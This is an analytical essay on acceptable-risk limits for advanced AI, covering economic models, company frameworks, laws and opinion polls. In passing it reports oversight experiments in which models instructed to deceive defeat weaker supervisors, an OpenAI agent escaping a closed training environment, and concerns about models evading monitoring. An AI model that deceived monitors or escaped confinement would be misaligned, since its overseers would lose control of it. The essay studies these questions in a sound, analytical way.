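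If the danger instead grows towards a maximum yearly risk as people get richer, the preferred case allows that maximum to be about 1 in 11,000. With logarithmic utility, it can be 1.7%.

Growiec and Prettner then asked what people should pay to remove the risk. Even with logarithmic utility, people should give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because at 30% growth their consumption would return to today's level within seven years. Growiec and Prettner concluded that the world spends far too little on making AI safe. That conclusion is more robust than their cut-offs because it does not depend on the extreme values of a year of life.

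### Bostrom on timing

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts years of life instead of consumption, and only the years of people alive today. He compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die too unless medicine improves a great deal.

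Bostrom assumes the average living person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing and everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for about 1,400 years. Launching it would then raise life expectancy at any extinction risk δ below 97.1%, because (1 − δ) × 1,400 would be more than 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

These figures show when a launch would raise life expectancy, which is much weaker than showing that the risk is acceptable. By the same test, a launch certain to kill 96% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would be an improvement, because the average would be 56 years. Discounting at 3% a year lowers the 97% to about 44%.

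Most of the paper is about when to launch. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people die in the meantime. Bostrom's formula implies launching once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r), where m₀ is the yearly death rate now, m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. He sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400.

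| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is below | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

When the risk falls slowly, the acceptable risk is higher, because waiting gains little. The right launch date differs from person to person, and Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier one. If the risk falls by 10% a year, someone with ten years left should want a launch once it is below 48%, while someone with sixty years left should wait until it is below 13%.

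The table exaggerates how many people would die during a short wait. Its death rate of 1/40 a year would mean 200 million deaths annually, but Bostrom's figure of 170,000 a day comes to about 62 million. The actual rate is lower because most people alive are young and will die later. If the formula uses the actual rate, and the risk falls by 10% a year, the risk level at which to launch drops from 19% to about 6%.

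In more elaborate versions, Bostrom assumes that safety work goes fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. The best plan is then often to develop the technology quickly and pause for a few months or years before releasing it fully, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Objections to the models

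In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations. He finds this especially odd because Bostrom's earlier work gave so much weight to people who might live in the far future. In 2003 Bostrom had argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. One reply in the comments under the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that leaving out future generations need not be correct to be worth studying, since it may be part of a more plausible view. Another commenter argued that most people do care mainly about those now alive, and cited the unprompted answers that Schubert and colleagues collected, although these changed too easily to be strong support.

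When Jones counts future people, the acceptable risk depends on whether AI reduces deaths as well as making people richer. If AI only makes people richer, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the planner discounts the future less, because an endless future is at stake and utility has a ceiling. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, but only if the lower death rate makes the population grow faster for ever. In a simpler example, the number of births stays fixed and life expectancy doubles, so the population doubles and the acceptable risk is at most 50%. Both the 90% and 50% figures rest on the strong assumption that people who refuse the gamble will never, in an endless future, get longer lives in any other way.

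With logarithmic utility, the acceptable risk depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. In Growiec and Prettner's tables, raising growth from 5% to 40% raises the acceptable risk from 9% to 53%. The growth rate matters much less with higher risk aversion. For example, the planner in Jones's model accepts only a slightly bigger risk for infinite consumption than for 10% growth.

The benefits people could get without the gamble matter more. If safer technology raised growth to 4% a year, Jones's cut-off would fall from 4.9% to 2.4%. If ordinary medicine could halve the death rate without superintelligence, the 29% cut-off would fall to 4.3%, even with normal growth. Fischhoff's argument that acceptable risk depends on the alternatives applies here too.

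A planner can also choose the best option without people's consent. Haggstrom criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent, and thinks nobody should launch superintelligence unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000, though he offers no survey to support this. The reply in the online comments is that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still benefit from an analysis of the options. This is a fair defence of the analysis. But a patient can refuse surgery, while a launch would endanger everyone, including those who refused, as the collider and flu experiments did.

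Growiec and Prettner suspect that the political leaders and company heads likely to make the decision are unusually fond of risk. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021), an earlier attempt at the timing problem, found that a risk of a few per cent could easily be rational for humanity to take, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should take larger risks.

Finally, waiting may make the technology much safer with little loss. Jones acknowledged that his model leaves out delay and spending on safety. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025) lists his later paper on how much to spend. Houlden (2024) added the option of pausing to Jones's model from *The AI Dilemma* and, after correcting an error in the code in 2025, found that a pause was the best choice in some cases.

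Jones's figures imply that, with risk aversion of 2, delaying 10% growth by a year loses about as much welfare as adding 0.2 percentage points of extinction risk. If AI would also double life expectancy, the figure is about 0.65 points. Bostrom's formula gives 2.4 points when the remaining risk is small, or about 0.7 with the actual death rate. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it removes more extinction risk than the delay is equivalent to. If the risk is 10% and researchers can reduce it by a tenth in a year, they remove one percentage point.

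Bostrom replies that real pauses may go wrong. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, computing hardware might keep improving, making progress more sudden when the pause ends, and a temporary ban might become permanent. He thinks a pause by a single leading company, which lasts only until its rivals catch up, is less dangerous in these ways than a ban by governments. Nobody has quantified these dangers, but since a year of research might remove only a percentage point or so of risk, a badly designed pause could easily add more risk than it removes.

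## Limits set by AI companies and governments, 2023 to 2026

The economists' cut-offs have had little visible effect on AI developers. Since 2023 the leading companies have published documents explaining when they would hold back a model or add safeguards, and governments have begun to require such documents. Almost all of the documents base these decisions on what a model can do. No major company or government has stated the largest probability of catastrophe it would accept.

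### Risk, capability and compute

Koessler and colleagues compare risk thresholds with two substitutes that are easier to measure. A risk threshold for AI might forbid a release that adds more than a stated amount to the chance of a biological attack. A capability threshold requires extra safeguards once a model can do something specific, such as guide an untrained person through making a weapon. A compute threshold applies once training uses a set amount of arithmetic. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

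Before training starts, developers know roughly how much compute they will use, so compute is a convenient way to decide which models to examine more closely. But it is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, and the model's capabilities are a better one. The harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get hold of it, and how well society has prepared.

A company can derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold if it has a risk model, meaning an account of the steps that lead from a capability to a harm. Suppose, for illustration, that a government allows a model to add at most 1 in 1,000 a year to the chance of a biological attack that kills thousands of people. Analysts think that 20 groups a year would attempt one, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding without AI. If the model raises each group's chance to q, the added risk is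 about

20 × (q − 0.00001)

Setting this equal to 0.001 gives q = 0.00006. The model is therefore allowed to make an attacker up to six times as likely to succeed. The company can test for this, perhaps by comparing how far volunteers get on harmless stand-in tasks with and without the model. If safeguards stop 95% of the groups from getting any help from the model, the limit rises from six times to about 100 times. If there are really 200 groups and no safeguards, it falls to 1.5 times.

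Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and focused less on how likely that harm was. This can make a threshold too strict or too loose.

The number of dangers that a limit covers also matters. American regulators used to apply a separate limit of 30 in a million to each of three hazards of a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. In 2016 they replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined, which is about the same total. To find the total risk it accepts, an AI company with separate limits for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control would have to add them up, and a government would have to add up the totals for all the companies.

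### For and against a number

Koessler and colleagues' best argument for a risk threshold is that it is chosen in advance. A company that has already spent a great deal on a finished model has every reason to decide that its risk is acceptable, and a number set beforehand makes that harder. A threshold also lets a company compare dangers in a common unit, so it doesn't spend heavily on a small risk while ignoring a larger one. And it leaves engineers free to find the cheapest way of meeting the limit, an advantage of numerical limits that Starr and Whipple also liked.

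But a fixed limit tempts companies to adjust their risk estimates. If a model comes out slightly over the limit, the company can revise its assumptions until the estimate falls slightly under, and an outsider would struggle to prove that it had cheated. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking each expert to estimate only one step of a biological attack. Regulators could also make their own estimates, though they would need considerable expertise.

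Another objection is that AI, like electricity, has more uses than anyone can list, and nobody holds power companies responsible for everything done with electricity. Koessler and colleagues answer that a regulator can apply the limit only to certain harms, such as large-scale harm from a single event for which no other business could be held to account.

Weighing the benefits is harder. Shipping regulators used airlines' revenue to calculate aviation's economic benefit for each death it causes, then applied the same ratio to ships. Applied to AI, this method would leave out many scientific advances, because they may not show up in any company's revenue. It would also count money that customers would otherwise have spent on something else.

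Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. A company could find that one of its capability thresholds allows too much risk and still keep it, if the capability is very useful or the risk estimate seems unreliable. This is reasonable while estimates are poor, but almost any valuable model would qualify for the exception, and the company itself would decide whether it did.

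### What the companies have promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They could define the thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the setting in which people use a model. Companies could therefore state a threshold as a probability, but they did not have to.

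OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework rates a capability "High" if it could amplify existing routes to such harm and "Critical" if it could open new ones. This roughly covers the severity half of a risk threshold, but the framework gives no probability for either level. Google DeepMind's framework uses "critical capability levels" for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, also without a probability.

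Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, bases the safeguards it requires on what the company's models can do. Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that pausing would not help if less careful developers carried on.

Under its framework of February 2025, Meta starts from particular disasters and judges whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of them. The framework that Elon Musk's company xAI published in August 2025 comes closest to setting a numerical limit on risk. It required xAI's model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of forbidden requests, mostly about weapons. But this measures how often a safeguard breaks during a test, which doesn't establish the chance that somebody then kills thousands of people.

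*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) observes that AI companies often depart from established risk management, in which an organisation decides during planning how much risk it will accept, before analysing the risks it has. The companies have largely skipped that decision and gone straight to testing models.

### What the law requires

The EU published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. A signatory must define risk tiers for each systemic risk it identifies and explain why it considers a given tier acceptable. The tiers must be measurable and stated in terms of capabilities. The company may add risk estimates, but the code sets no probability of its own.

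California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes their thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, but it gives no numerical threshold for likelihood, requiring only that the risk be "foreseeable and material".

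New York's legislature went further in June 2025, passing a bill that would have forbidden releasing a model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The original bill left courts to decide what "unreasonable" meant. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law, and it is due to take effect in January 2027.

| Document | How it sets the limit | Does it state an acceptable probability of catastrophe? |
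|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Each company chooses | No, but a company may |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic frameworks | Capabilities | No |
| Meta framework, 2025 | Whether a model uniquely enables a disaster | No |
| xAI framework, 2025 | Partly by share of forbidden requests answered | No, only a failure rate in tests |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Tiers based on capabilities | No, but a company may |
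| California law | Published thresholds, with catastrophe defined by deaths or damage | No |
| New York law | Similar to California's | No |

### A baseline that moves

Many of the dangers that companies test for existed before AI. Criminals already break into computers, so it makes little sense to blame a model for every cyberattack committed with it. Marginal risk is how much a model adds to such a danger, compared with a baseline. Koessler and colleagues prefer this measure for dangers that predate AI, as long as companies state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

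Choosing the baseline is difficult. A company might compare its model with a world without AI, with the models its rivals already sell, or with those it expects them to release soon. If it uses the models already on sale, the baseline rises with every release. Suppose a rule lets each new model add 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, measured against the models already available. Ten companies that each release four models a year could raise that chance by 0.4 percentage points in one year and 2 points in five, even if every release complied with the rule. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies also count the models they expect from rivals, each can be reckless because it expects the others to be.

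OpenAI's 2025 framework uses both a fixed baseline and one that depends on competitors. For biological weapons, it compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021. But OpenAI also reserves the right to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to acknowledge any such change publicly and to remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's 2024 policy contained a similar exception, on the ground that Anthropic would then add little to the risk.

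These exceptions have some merit, because withholding a slightly safer model protects nobody if anyone can download a dangerous one for free. A regulator can avoid much of the problem by limiting the total risk and dividing it among companies, as Kinchin did when he allowed each of Britain's reactors a hundredth of the risk from meteorites. A company can't do this alone because it doesn't control how much risk its rivals take.

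### The Compton constant

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by the physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses the name "Compton constant" for the probability that superintelligence escapes human control. The paper gives Compton's own figure for the atomic bomb as three in 100,000, ten times the one Pearl Buck reported. Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the Compton constant. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'", he told The Guardian, whose article *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported his own figure as 90%.

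The paper's experiments are games in which a weaker AI model tries to supervise a stronger one that is trying to outwit it. Tegmark and his students rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points out of eleven. At a 400-point gap, they estimated that supervision would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debate game, 9.4% in a war game, and at rates in between in two other games. The debate result is barely better than chance, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. The war game's failure rate, about 91%, is close to Tegmark's 90%.

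These results can't support a forecast of 90%, and the paper doesn't use them to make one. Tegmark and his students describe the games as simplified and note that they told the models to deceive, whereas a more realistic test would train them to deceive. They expect the method to estimate the Compton constant only after researchers apply it to more realistic settings.

Their treatment of repeated risk is more immediately useful. If every new generation of AI carries a chance p of permanent loss of control, and a generation arrives every τ years, the time until the chance of still having control drops to one half is

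half-life = τ × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p)

If each generation of AI models carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, the cumulative risk reaches 50% after about 69 years with one generation a year, but in less than six years with one a month. A limit on the risk per model would therefore allow more total risk over a given period if companies released models more often, just as a limit per flight-hour allows more total risk for aircraft that fly more.

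The Compton constant is an estimate of risk, and someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Tegmark hopes that if several companies agreed on a figure, it would create the "political will" for worldwide safety rules. A figure of 90% would probably do so, but at 0.5% governments might well disagree about whether to stop development.

### A failure rate set in public

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) argue that no major AI framework defines "acceptable risk" in numbers. They propose that a public authority set the highest acceptable failure rate, δ, and the range of conditions in which it applies. Statistical tests would then show whether a system meets it. They compare δ to a speed limit, which reflects a judgement about how many road deaths a country will tolerate in exchange for being able to travel.

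One example is a car's automatic braking system that has to recognise pedestrians. Without needing access to the system's inner workings, the tester makes many copies of a photograph, each with random glare, scratches or noise, and records the system's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer. If those scores follow a bell curve, the tester can calculate how often the system would choose a wrong answer. Averaging over many photographs and adding a margin of error gives an upper limit on the failure rate, and the system passes if this is below δ, the maximum acceptable rate.

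Levy and Perl borrow aviation's one in a billion for δ and want 99% confidence. They calculate the margin of error with Hoeffding's inequality, a formula for how far an average of n random tests may lie from the truth:

n = ln(1/0.01) / (2 × margin²)

This gives about 23,000 photographs for a margin of one percentage point, and 2.3 billion billion for a margin of one in a billion. A laboratory that tested a million photographs a second would need about 73,000 years to test the larger number. A simpler test, which passes a system only if it never fails, would need about 4.6 billion photographs, which is feasible if somebody can collect them. So the proposal could work for modest failure rates but, as described, not for the failure rate in its main example.

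Levy and Perl's certificate is also far from a measure of catastrophic risk, because it covers only random disturbances within a chosen range. It excludes deliberate attacks and unfamiliar situations, which are the most likely routes to a disaster with advanced AI. Language models also tend to fail the bell-curve check when testers add random typing errors. In one comparison the method's estimate was still within 0.17 percentage points of the true value, but an error of that size is 1.7 million times a limit of one in a billion.

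Levy and Perl's scheme may be more valuable for its division of labour than for its statistics. A developer could not sell a system until a public body had written down how often the system may fail and explained why it chose that limit.

### The 2026 proposals to limit intelligence

In November 2026 the discussion turned to limiting how intelligent AI may become. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's internal record of how well its models predict text and proposed perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. A perplexity of 4 means that a model is on average as unsure about the next piece of text as if it had four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Developers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

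On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI did not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

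Letting the limits rise with human ability could bring back the problem of the moving baseline. If "human ability" includes what people can do with an AI assistant, better AI will raise the limits on AI.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that loss misses what models learn afterwards through reinforcement learning, a second stage of training that rewards good answers. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on a combined measure of ability, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

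Companies could also stay within the limit by making their model's loss look worse without weakening the model. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of a model that never expects the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text worse but could still be very capable. They still thought a limit would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing development.

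Kaplan still worried that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models with unintended aims. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan wanted developers to also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly thought that AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserved at least as much attention as model performance.

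On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its existing threshold for AI speeding up AI research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Five days earlier, METR, an independent evaluator, had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were quite uncertain what to make of it.

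This is the clearest example so far of a company announcing that it has crossed one of its own lines. The line concerns the speed of research, so the public can't infer from the crossing whether the chance of a catastrophe is now one in a million or one in ten. Outsiders also could not check much of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Its stated reason was that the material could help other developers go faster.

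### Why companies avoid a number

The reason companies can most easily defend is that nobody can estimate the risk well. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk by combining the known failure rates of its pumps, valves and pipes. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains that modern AI can't be broken down this way, and that an AI system may fail in ways its designers never imagined. It recommends estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten.

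Even a wide range of risk estimates would often be enough to apply a limit. If the limit is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe and the estimates run from one in 10,000 to one in ten, the model exceeds the limit. Uncertainty justifies withholding a decision only when the range includes the limit. Even then, companies could at least publish a limit and say that they can't yet show they meet it.

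AI companies have legal reasons not to publish a numerical limit on the risk they accept. If a company publicly accepted even a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing everyone, lawyers for anyone it later harmed could quote that statement against it. Phrases like "adequate safeguards" carry much less legal risk. Levy and Perl expect that a failure rate set by a public authority might eventually become a benchmark for courts, as limits in aviation and medicine have. Developers who met it might then have some legal protection, which they would not get from a number they had chosen themselves.

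Competition also discourages strict limits, because the company with the strictest one has to stop first. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a closed training environment. Pachocki also acknowledged that publishing his perplexity figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood.

A less respectable reason may be that any credible limit would be hard to meet. According to Tegmark and his students, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has put the chance of losing control at 10% to 20%. A company run by someone with that view could not adopt a limit of one in 1,000 for the total risk to the world and keep building. It could adopt that limit for the risk it adds itself, but only by arguing that most of the danger comes from its rivals.

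### Who may set the limit

Levy and Perl argue that a developer can't choose the limit δ itself, because the choice is a judgement about how much risk society will tolerate. Koessler and colleagues also prefer that regulators set the limit, but want companies to experiment with limits in the meantime. A company that sets its own limit receives much of the profit from a release, while everyone shares the risk. For the same reason, people would distrust a chemical firm that proposed its own risk limit for a neighbouring town.

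In practice, governments depend on the companies for much of what they would need to know. Koessler and colleagues point out that developers understand their models and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about who might misuse them and where society is vulnerable. Neither can estimate the risk well alone. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let evaluators from several independent organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk staff. That could improve the estimate, but evaluators have no more authority than engineers to decide how much danger the public should accept.

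As with pandemic research, a government answers only to its own citizens, and one that wants its companies to win may choose a loose limit. But companies already decide how much risk to accept whenever they release a model, so waiting for a perfectly representative body leaves the decision to them.

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI wrote that people around the world should "democratically decide" on the bounds for AI systems, and that it did not yet know how to design a way for them to do so. In November 2026 it said that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but still offered no procedure for making that decision.

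## What the public says it would accept from advanced AI, 2023 to 2026

Polls are the closest anyone has come so far to asking ordinary people how much risk of catastrophe they would accept from advanced AI. There have been many since 2023, but they mostly ask how worried people are and how much regulation they want. The answers don't show how much risk people would accept, because a worried person may accept more than a calm one in return for a large enough benefit. One Australian survey did ask people about specific probabilities of catastrophe.

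### The SARA survey

Researchers at the University of Queensland run the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA). *Australians are concerned about AI risks* reports that, in an earlier round, about one in three Australians thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years. Respondents rated AI the third most likely cause, behind nuclear war and climate change but ahead of pandemics and asteroids.

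The team questioned 933 Australians for the 2025 round. It compiled the technical report that November, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). The psychologist Noetel set out the main results in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026).

| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| How safe AI should be | 94% expect it to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation |
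| A 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and 20 more years of life | Half would not accept it |
| A ten-year delay to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5% | 80% would support it |
| A 50-year delay | A majority would support it |
| Whether government should put managing risks or driving innovation first | 72% chose managing risks |
| Whether government will regulate AI too little or too much | 74% fear too little, 26% too much |
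| Trust in technology companies to ensure that AI is safe | 23% |

The question about a 1% risk is the most useful because it includes both a probability and a benefit. If half the sample refused, the typical Australian's limit for that benefit is around 1% or lower. The margin of error for 933 people is about three points either way, so the people who refused may be a narrow majority or a narrow minority.

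By Bostrom's life-expectancy test, someone with 40 years left to live should accept any risk of death below 33% in exchange for another 20 years. The Australians who refused a 1% risk may have been thinking of their children and of people not yet born. They may also have doubted that AI would deliver the benefits, or treated the question as a vote for or against AI. Their refusal alone doesn't show which of these reasons they had.

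Haggstrom guessed that most people would refuse a 1% risk even for the chance to live to 1,000. The offer in SARA was far less extra life, and about half refused it, so he probably underestimated how many people would accept the risk for a chance to live to 1,000, though nobody has tested this.

A limit of 1% would still be very loose by regulators' standards. If the catastrophe killed everyone, a 1% risk would give each person the same chance of dying as a century at HSE's limit for people living near a plant. If it killed a tenth of humanity, the equivalent would be ten years at that limit.

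Jones's growth model provides a check on the delay question, using his risk aversion of 2 and assuming that the catastrophe kills everyone. If AI only makes people richer, his planner would agree with the 80%, because a 5% risk is slightly above the 4.9% the planner would accept even without the option of waiting. If AI also doubles life expectancy, the planner would narrowly disagree, because going ahead at once gives a welfare of 435 in the model's units, compared with 430 for waiting ten years and 369 for waiting 50.

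A majority of Australians supported a delay that Jones's planner would consider a great loss if AI could lengthen lives. Many of the adults who answered would die before a 50-year delay ended. They must either care a good deal about people who will live after them or expect little from AI for themselves.

Supporting a delay also doesn't mean accepting the 0.5% risk that remains after it. Someone who would accept no risk of catastrophe will still choose to wait if offered only 5% now or 0.5% later. The 80% therefore probably includes many who refused the 1% deal.

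### Is AI 4,000 times riskier than people want?

Noetel compared forecasts of AI catastrophe with aviation's level of safety, which 94% of respondents expect from AI, and concluded that AI is at least 4,000 times too risky. He asked readers to imagine five Dreamliners crashing every day. According to his article, flying kills about 150 people a year, with a 1 in 30 million risk of death per flight, while expert forecasters put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 2% to 12% by 2100.

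The article gives a risk per flight alongside a risk that builds up over 75 years. Dividing one by the other would be a mistake and would give a multiple of 600,000, not 4,000, so Noetel must have calculated his multiple another way. Four thousand times 150 deaths is 600,000 deaths a year, or about 1,640 a day, which is five Dreamliners carrying some 330 people each. His multiple therefore compares expected deaths per year with actual deaths per year, so the units match.

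His article doesn't show how he arrived at 600,000, but the figure can be reproduced from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, held in 2022. It defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years. The superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave AI a 2.13% chance of causing one by 2100, and a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction. The expected deaths are then

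0.38% × 8 billion + 1.75% × 800 million = 44 million

where 1.75% is the chance of a catastrophe that stops short of extinction, counted at the minimum death toll. Over 75 years this comes to about 590,000 deaths a year, or 3,900 times the toll from flying. The tournament's AI experts gave 12% and 3%, and the same sum for them gives about 28,000 times, close to the 30,000 that Noetel attributes to AI experts.

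The multiple is still fragile, because flying can be measured in several reasonable ways. The table uses the superforecasters' figures throughout.

| What is compared | AI's risk as a multiple of flying's |
|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 and chance of death on one flight (mismatched units) | 640,000 |
| Expected deaths per year worldwide, with 150 in aviation | 3,900 |
| The same, with the 394 deaths IATA counted in 2025 | 1,500 |
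| One person's risk over 75 years, with ten flights a year at 1 in 30 million | 220 |
| The same, at IATA's five-year average of 1 in 8.3 million per flight | 60 |

In every row but the first, AI is 60 to 3,900 times as dangerous as flying. The spread is mostly because the average person on Earth takes less than one flight a year. A frequent flyer accepts far more risk from aviation than the world average, and someone who never flies accepts almost none.

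Probably few of the 94% had any of these measures in mind. They picked a familiar standard, and they may have been thinking of the care that engineers and inspectors take rather than of a death rate. The gap also depends on whose AI forecast one believes, because the aviation figure comes from counting crashes and the AI figure from people's opinions. But expected deaths leave out catastrophe aversion, so they probably understate the objection to AI.

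Taken literally, aviation's standard is much stricter than the limit implied by the 1% question. An event that kills everyone would match aviation's 150 deaths a year, on average, only if its chance were 1 in 53 million a year. That is about 1 in 710,000 over 75 years, or 7,000 times lower than 1%. Yet if 94% wanted aviation's safety and only half refused the 1% deal, at least 44% of the sample wanted aviation's safety but did not refuse the deal. Those answers can be consistent, because the 1% risk came with a large benefit. But a factor of 7,000 is a lot for the benefit to explain, and I suspect few respondents saw the two questions as being about the same quantity.

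### What people would give up

Public First, a London polling firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September 2026. In the poll, 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Another 22% saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026).

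When the same people chose between two views, 48% agreed that AI is "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted developers to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. People who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 preferred a pause by 58% to 28%, and Donald Trump's voters by 44% to 40%.

Since 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity and only 48% chose a pause, at least 15% of the sample saw that risk but did not choose a pause. Some of them may accept the risk for the benefits. Others may think that a pause would fail or would only help another country get ahead. On that last point, Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes Politico's summary that the poll's respondents were "split" on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind.

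The benefits of AI persuaded fewer people than the prospect of losing a lead did. A voter who would happily do without a new medicine may still think slowing down is dangerous if it could leave China with a powerful technology that America lacks.

American voters answered very differently in a December 2025 Fox News poll. About eight in ten wanted AI developed carefully, and two in ten wanted it developed fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Voters could choose the careful option without saying they would let China win, whereas Politico's question stated that the country might fall behind. In May 2026, Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters whether the United States should coordinate its AI rules with other countries, which would be one way to slow down without falling behind. They split 51% to 49%.

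AP-NORC (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, asked Americans to rate the importance of each goal rather than choose between them. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about half rated innovation as highly, and slightly fewer gave that rating to competing with China. Asked about the pace of AI development, 64% thought it was too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow.

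Few people want to give up the technology. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it, although most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of Americans, almost half disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits, and 35.6% agreed that, given those benefits, it would be irresponsible not to create it.

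The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, polled 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It reported that 64% thought nobody should build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or thought nobody should ever build it. This figure combines people who would accept a sufficiently safe system with people who would accept none. The first group's condition is also hard to turn into a limit on risk, because "proven safe" might mean a one-in-a-million risk to an engineer and no risk at all to somebody else.

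### What specialists would accept

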